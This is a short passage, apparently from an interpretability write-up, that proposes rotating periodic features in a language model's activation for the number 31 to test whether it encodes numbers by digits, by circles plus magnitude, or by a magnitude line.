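One experiment could separate all three codes. It would take the activation for 31 and turn the circles of period 2, 5 and 10 to the angles for a number ending in 9, changing nothing else. If the model stores digits separately, its output should now fit 39. If it combines the circles with a smooth estimate of size, its output should fit 29, the number ending in 9 that is closest to 31. If a task depends only on a line of magnitude, the output should still fit a number of about 31. Running the experiment while the model compares the number with 35, adds 20 to it or repeats it would show which code each task uses.
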